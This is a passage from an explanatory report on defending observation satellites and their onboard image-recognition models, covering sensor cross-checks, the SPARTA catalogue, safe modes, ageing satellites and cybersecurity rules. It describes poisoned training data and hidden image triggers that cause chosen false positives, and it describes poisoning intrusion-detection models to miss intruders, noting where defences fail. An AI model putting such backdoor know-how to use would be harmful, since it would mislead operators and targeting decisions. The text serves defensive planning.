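A SAR satellite can pause its radar transmissions and listen. Anything it then receives on its own frequency, apart from late echoes and natural noise, comes from another transmitter. This can reveal a noise jammer or an air-defence radar, but not a deception jammer that transmits only when it receives a pulse. When the processing software finds a stripe of interference in an image, it should mark the area as unreadable, so that nobody assumes the ground there is empty because nothing was detected.

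### A second kind of sensor

Comparing a photograph with a radar image is useful because the two sensors fail in different ways. A pattern printed on a roof hardly changes the radar echo, and a forged echo doesn't appear in a photograph. The comparison can also expose an image that an intruder altered in a company's data centre, as long as the other image went through different computers.

Two cameras offer less protection than a camera and a radar, because the same painted pattern may fool the recognition model twice if both images go to the same model. A good decoy can still fool a camera and a radar together. For example, an inflatable launcher with metal reflectors has roughly the right shape and a strong radar echo.

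Comparing a satellite's data with data from a second satellite uses no extra power on the first, but someone has to task the second one and wait for it. The wait may be minutes with a large fleet or hours with a small one, and cloud can block the camera. No published experiment seems to have measured how often such a comparison catches a deliberate forgery, so the case for it rests mostly on physics and on errors that second sensors have caught.

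### The SPARTA catalogue

Engineers can match defences to attacks using SPARTA, a free catalogue released in 2022 by The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research company. According to the *SPARTA User Guide*, the catalogue covers both theoretically possible and demonstrated attacks, so an entry isn't evidence that an attack has happened.

SPARTA groups attacks under nine goals, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The Aerospace Corporation currently lists 87 techniques under these goals, many with several variants. They include hacking, jamming, false navigation signals and missiles. Version 3.2 had 90 countermeasures, graded by effectiveness, feasibility and cost, according to New Space Economy's *SPARTA Countermeasures* (2026). Version 4.0 added the ground segment. The Aerospace Corporation's *Ground Segment Cyber Defenses* sets out baseline protections for it and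 stricter ones for functions whose failure would have severe consequences.

The catalogue does cover attacks on machine learning. The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022, revised March 2026) describes poisoned training data and hidden triggers, including a simple pattern in an image that could cause a false positive at a time and place the attacker chooses. This is very close to the yellow square beside the bus. The company's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) describes poisoning intrusion-detection models so that they miss an intruder.

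SPARTA gives each entry a risk score from 1 to 25. For the most critical satellites, poisoning a model to misdirect the satellite scores 14, and poisoning a security monitor scores 18. Both are medium risks on SPARTA's scale. The scores are starting points for an operator's own assessment rather than measured probabilities.

The entry on misdirection lists eight countermeasures, of which only protecting the training data is specific to machine learning. This involves screening the data for statistically unusual examples, having people examine those, retesting the model over time, and keeping trusted earlier versions of the data and the model. But screening can miss backdoors that need no false labels, and retesting can miss any backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test images.

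None of the eight defences is a comparison with a second sensor. That is understandable in a catalogue about protecting spacecraft, but an operator could apply all eight and still have no independent check on a label.

SPARTA also describes signs of a possible attack, such as commands at unexpected times, changes to stored files or sudden clock adjustments. The Aerospace Corporation has built a detection system, DARS, that learns each satellite's normal telemetry and flags departures from it.

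### When a satellite should stop reporting identifications

When a satellite's labels may be wrong, it can keep taking pictures and leave the identification to people and computers on the ground instead of shutting down. Good reasons to do this include a model file that fails its hash check, a navigation position that doesn't match the predicted orbit, and wrong answers on test images stored on board. An unfamiliar scene, such as a region missing from the training data, is also a good reason, even without any sign of an attack.

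The time needed to send an image depends on the radio. The table assumes a 50-megabyte image and compares the slow CubeSat radio with a faster one that Fayyaz and colleagues mention.

| What the satellite sends | Size | At 9,600 bits per second | At 24 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label and coordinates | 100 bytes | 0.08 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| A cropped image of the object, 200 by 200 pixels | 120 kilobytes | 100 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
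| The whole image | 50 megabytes | 11.6 hours | 17 seconds |

With the faster radio, sending the image takes little time, and most of the delay is the wait for a ground station. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so with one well-placed station it might wait that long. It has to wait for the same station to send a label, unless another satellite can relay it. Without a relay, falling back to raw images therefore adds little more than the time analysts need to examine them. If the satellite normally delivers labels by relay within minutes, the fallback could add an hour or two.

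That delay would matter if the target is a mobile launcher, but a commander who can't wait could still use the label with a cropped image and a clear warning that the label is unconfirmed. The raw image has to bypass the suspect computer, because an intruder there could alter it too.

If the intruder may control more than the recognition model, the satellite needs a stronger response. SPARTA recommends a "cyber-safe mode", in which the satellite shuts down everything non-essential and runs a trusted copy of its software that ordinary commands can't change. Encryption and authentication stay on, because attackers would otherwise have a reason to cause an emergency. Fayyaz and colleagues also suggest that a CubeSat could enter a safe state by itself and report the alarm at its next contact with the ground.

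An attacker may want a satellite to enter safe mode, since it then takes no pictures. SPARTA tells designers to check whether an enemy could deliberately trigger each automatic reaction and gain from it. For an observation satellite, this favours a gradual response, in which the satellite withholds the labels at the first warning sign and stops taking pictures only on strong evidence of an intruder.

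### Satellites too old to update

Satellites can operate for 15 years or more, and nobody can visit most of them to replace a part. If the designers left out authentication, the onboard computer may not have the capacity to add it later. If they built in a key that can't be changed, the satellite depends on that key for the rest of its service life.

Mattar and colleagues point out that satellites launched in 2024 must still be secure in 2040, when quantum computers may be able to break the digital signatures in common use today. The replacements need more memory and bandwidth. A widely used signature today takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, an American standard designed to resist quantum computers, takes 2,420. At 9,600 bits per second, sending the larger signature takes two seconds instead of a twentieth of a second. That delay is acceptable for a model update but not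 for every short message.

Most defences for an old satellite have to be on the ground. The operator can check the satellite's radio fingerprint, and the ground station can sign each image on arrival, which protects the image as it passes through the data centres. Neither measure stops an attacker from commanding a satellite that accepts commands from anyone. The remaining option is for armed forces to require confirmation from another source before using the satellite's images for targeting.

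### Programmes and rules

Waterman (2026) reported in November, in *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250M Budget*, that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, has a new Cyber Protection Office with a budget of $250 million. According to Via Satellite (2025), the agency had already set up a space cyber programme in October 2025 as the central hub for this work, and held a training exercise that month with Space Delta 26, a Space Force unit. The NRO's total budget is secret, so outsiders can't tell what share goes to cybersecurity.

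The Department of Homeland Security is paying for tools that other operators can use. Via Satellite's *DHS Promotes Latest Space Cybersecurity Research in SPARTA* (2026) lists behaviour indicators published in April 2025 and a method for ranking countermeasures published in March 2026. According to Executive Gov, the department said in June that free, open-source threat detectors would follow within months.

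Using SPARTA is voluntary, but a buyer can make its sample requirements binding by copying them into a contract. This may be the quickest way for an armed force to raise standards at the companies that sell it images. The United States seems to have no general law on satellite cybersecurity. Under Space Policy Directive-5, a White House policy from 2020, operators should protect their command links and plan for attacks, but for private companies this is mostly guidance.

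The European Union has more binding rules. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the NIS2 Directive covers companies that run ground infrastructure for space services, and the Cyber Resilience Act will cover certain products used in space operations. The proposed EU Space Act would extend security duties to more of the companies that provide space services, but it is not yet law. It would exempt satellites used only for defence or national security, so it would be more relevant to commercial operators that also sell to armed forces.

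In May 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rated the space sector as highly critical for the first time. It also found that the sector's security is weaker than its importance requires, and apparently hasn't improved in the past year. Some organisations struggle with basics such as deciding who is responsible for security, separating their networks and fixing known flaws. Many have never tested their plans for responding to an attack.
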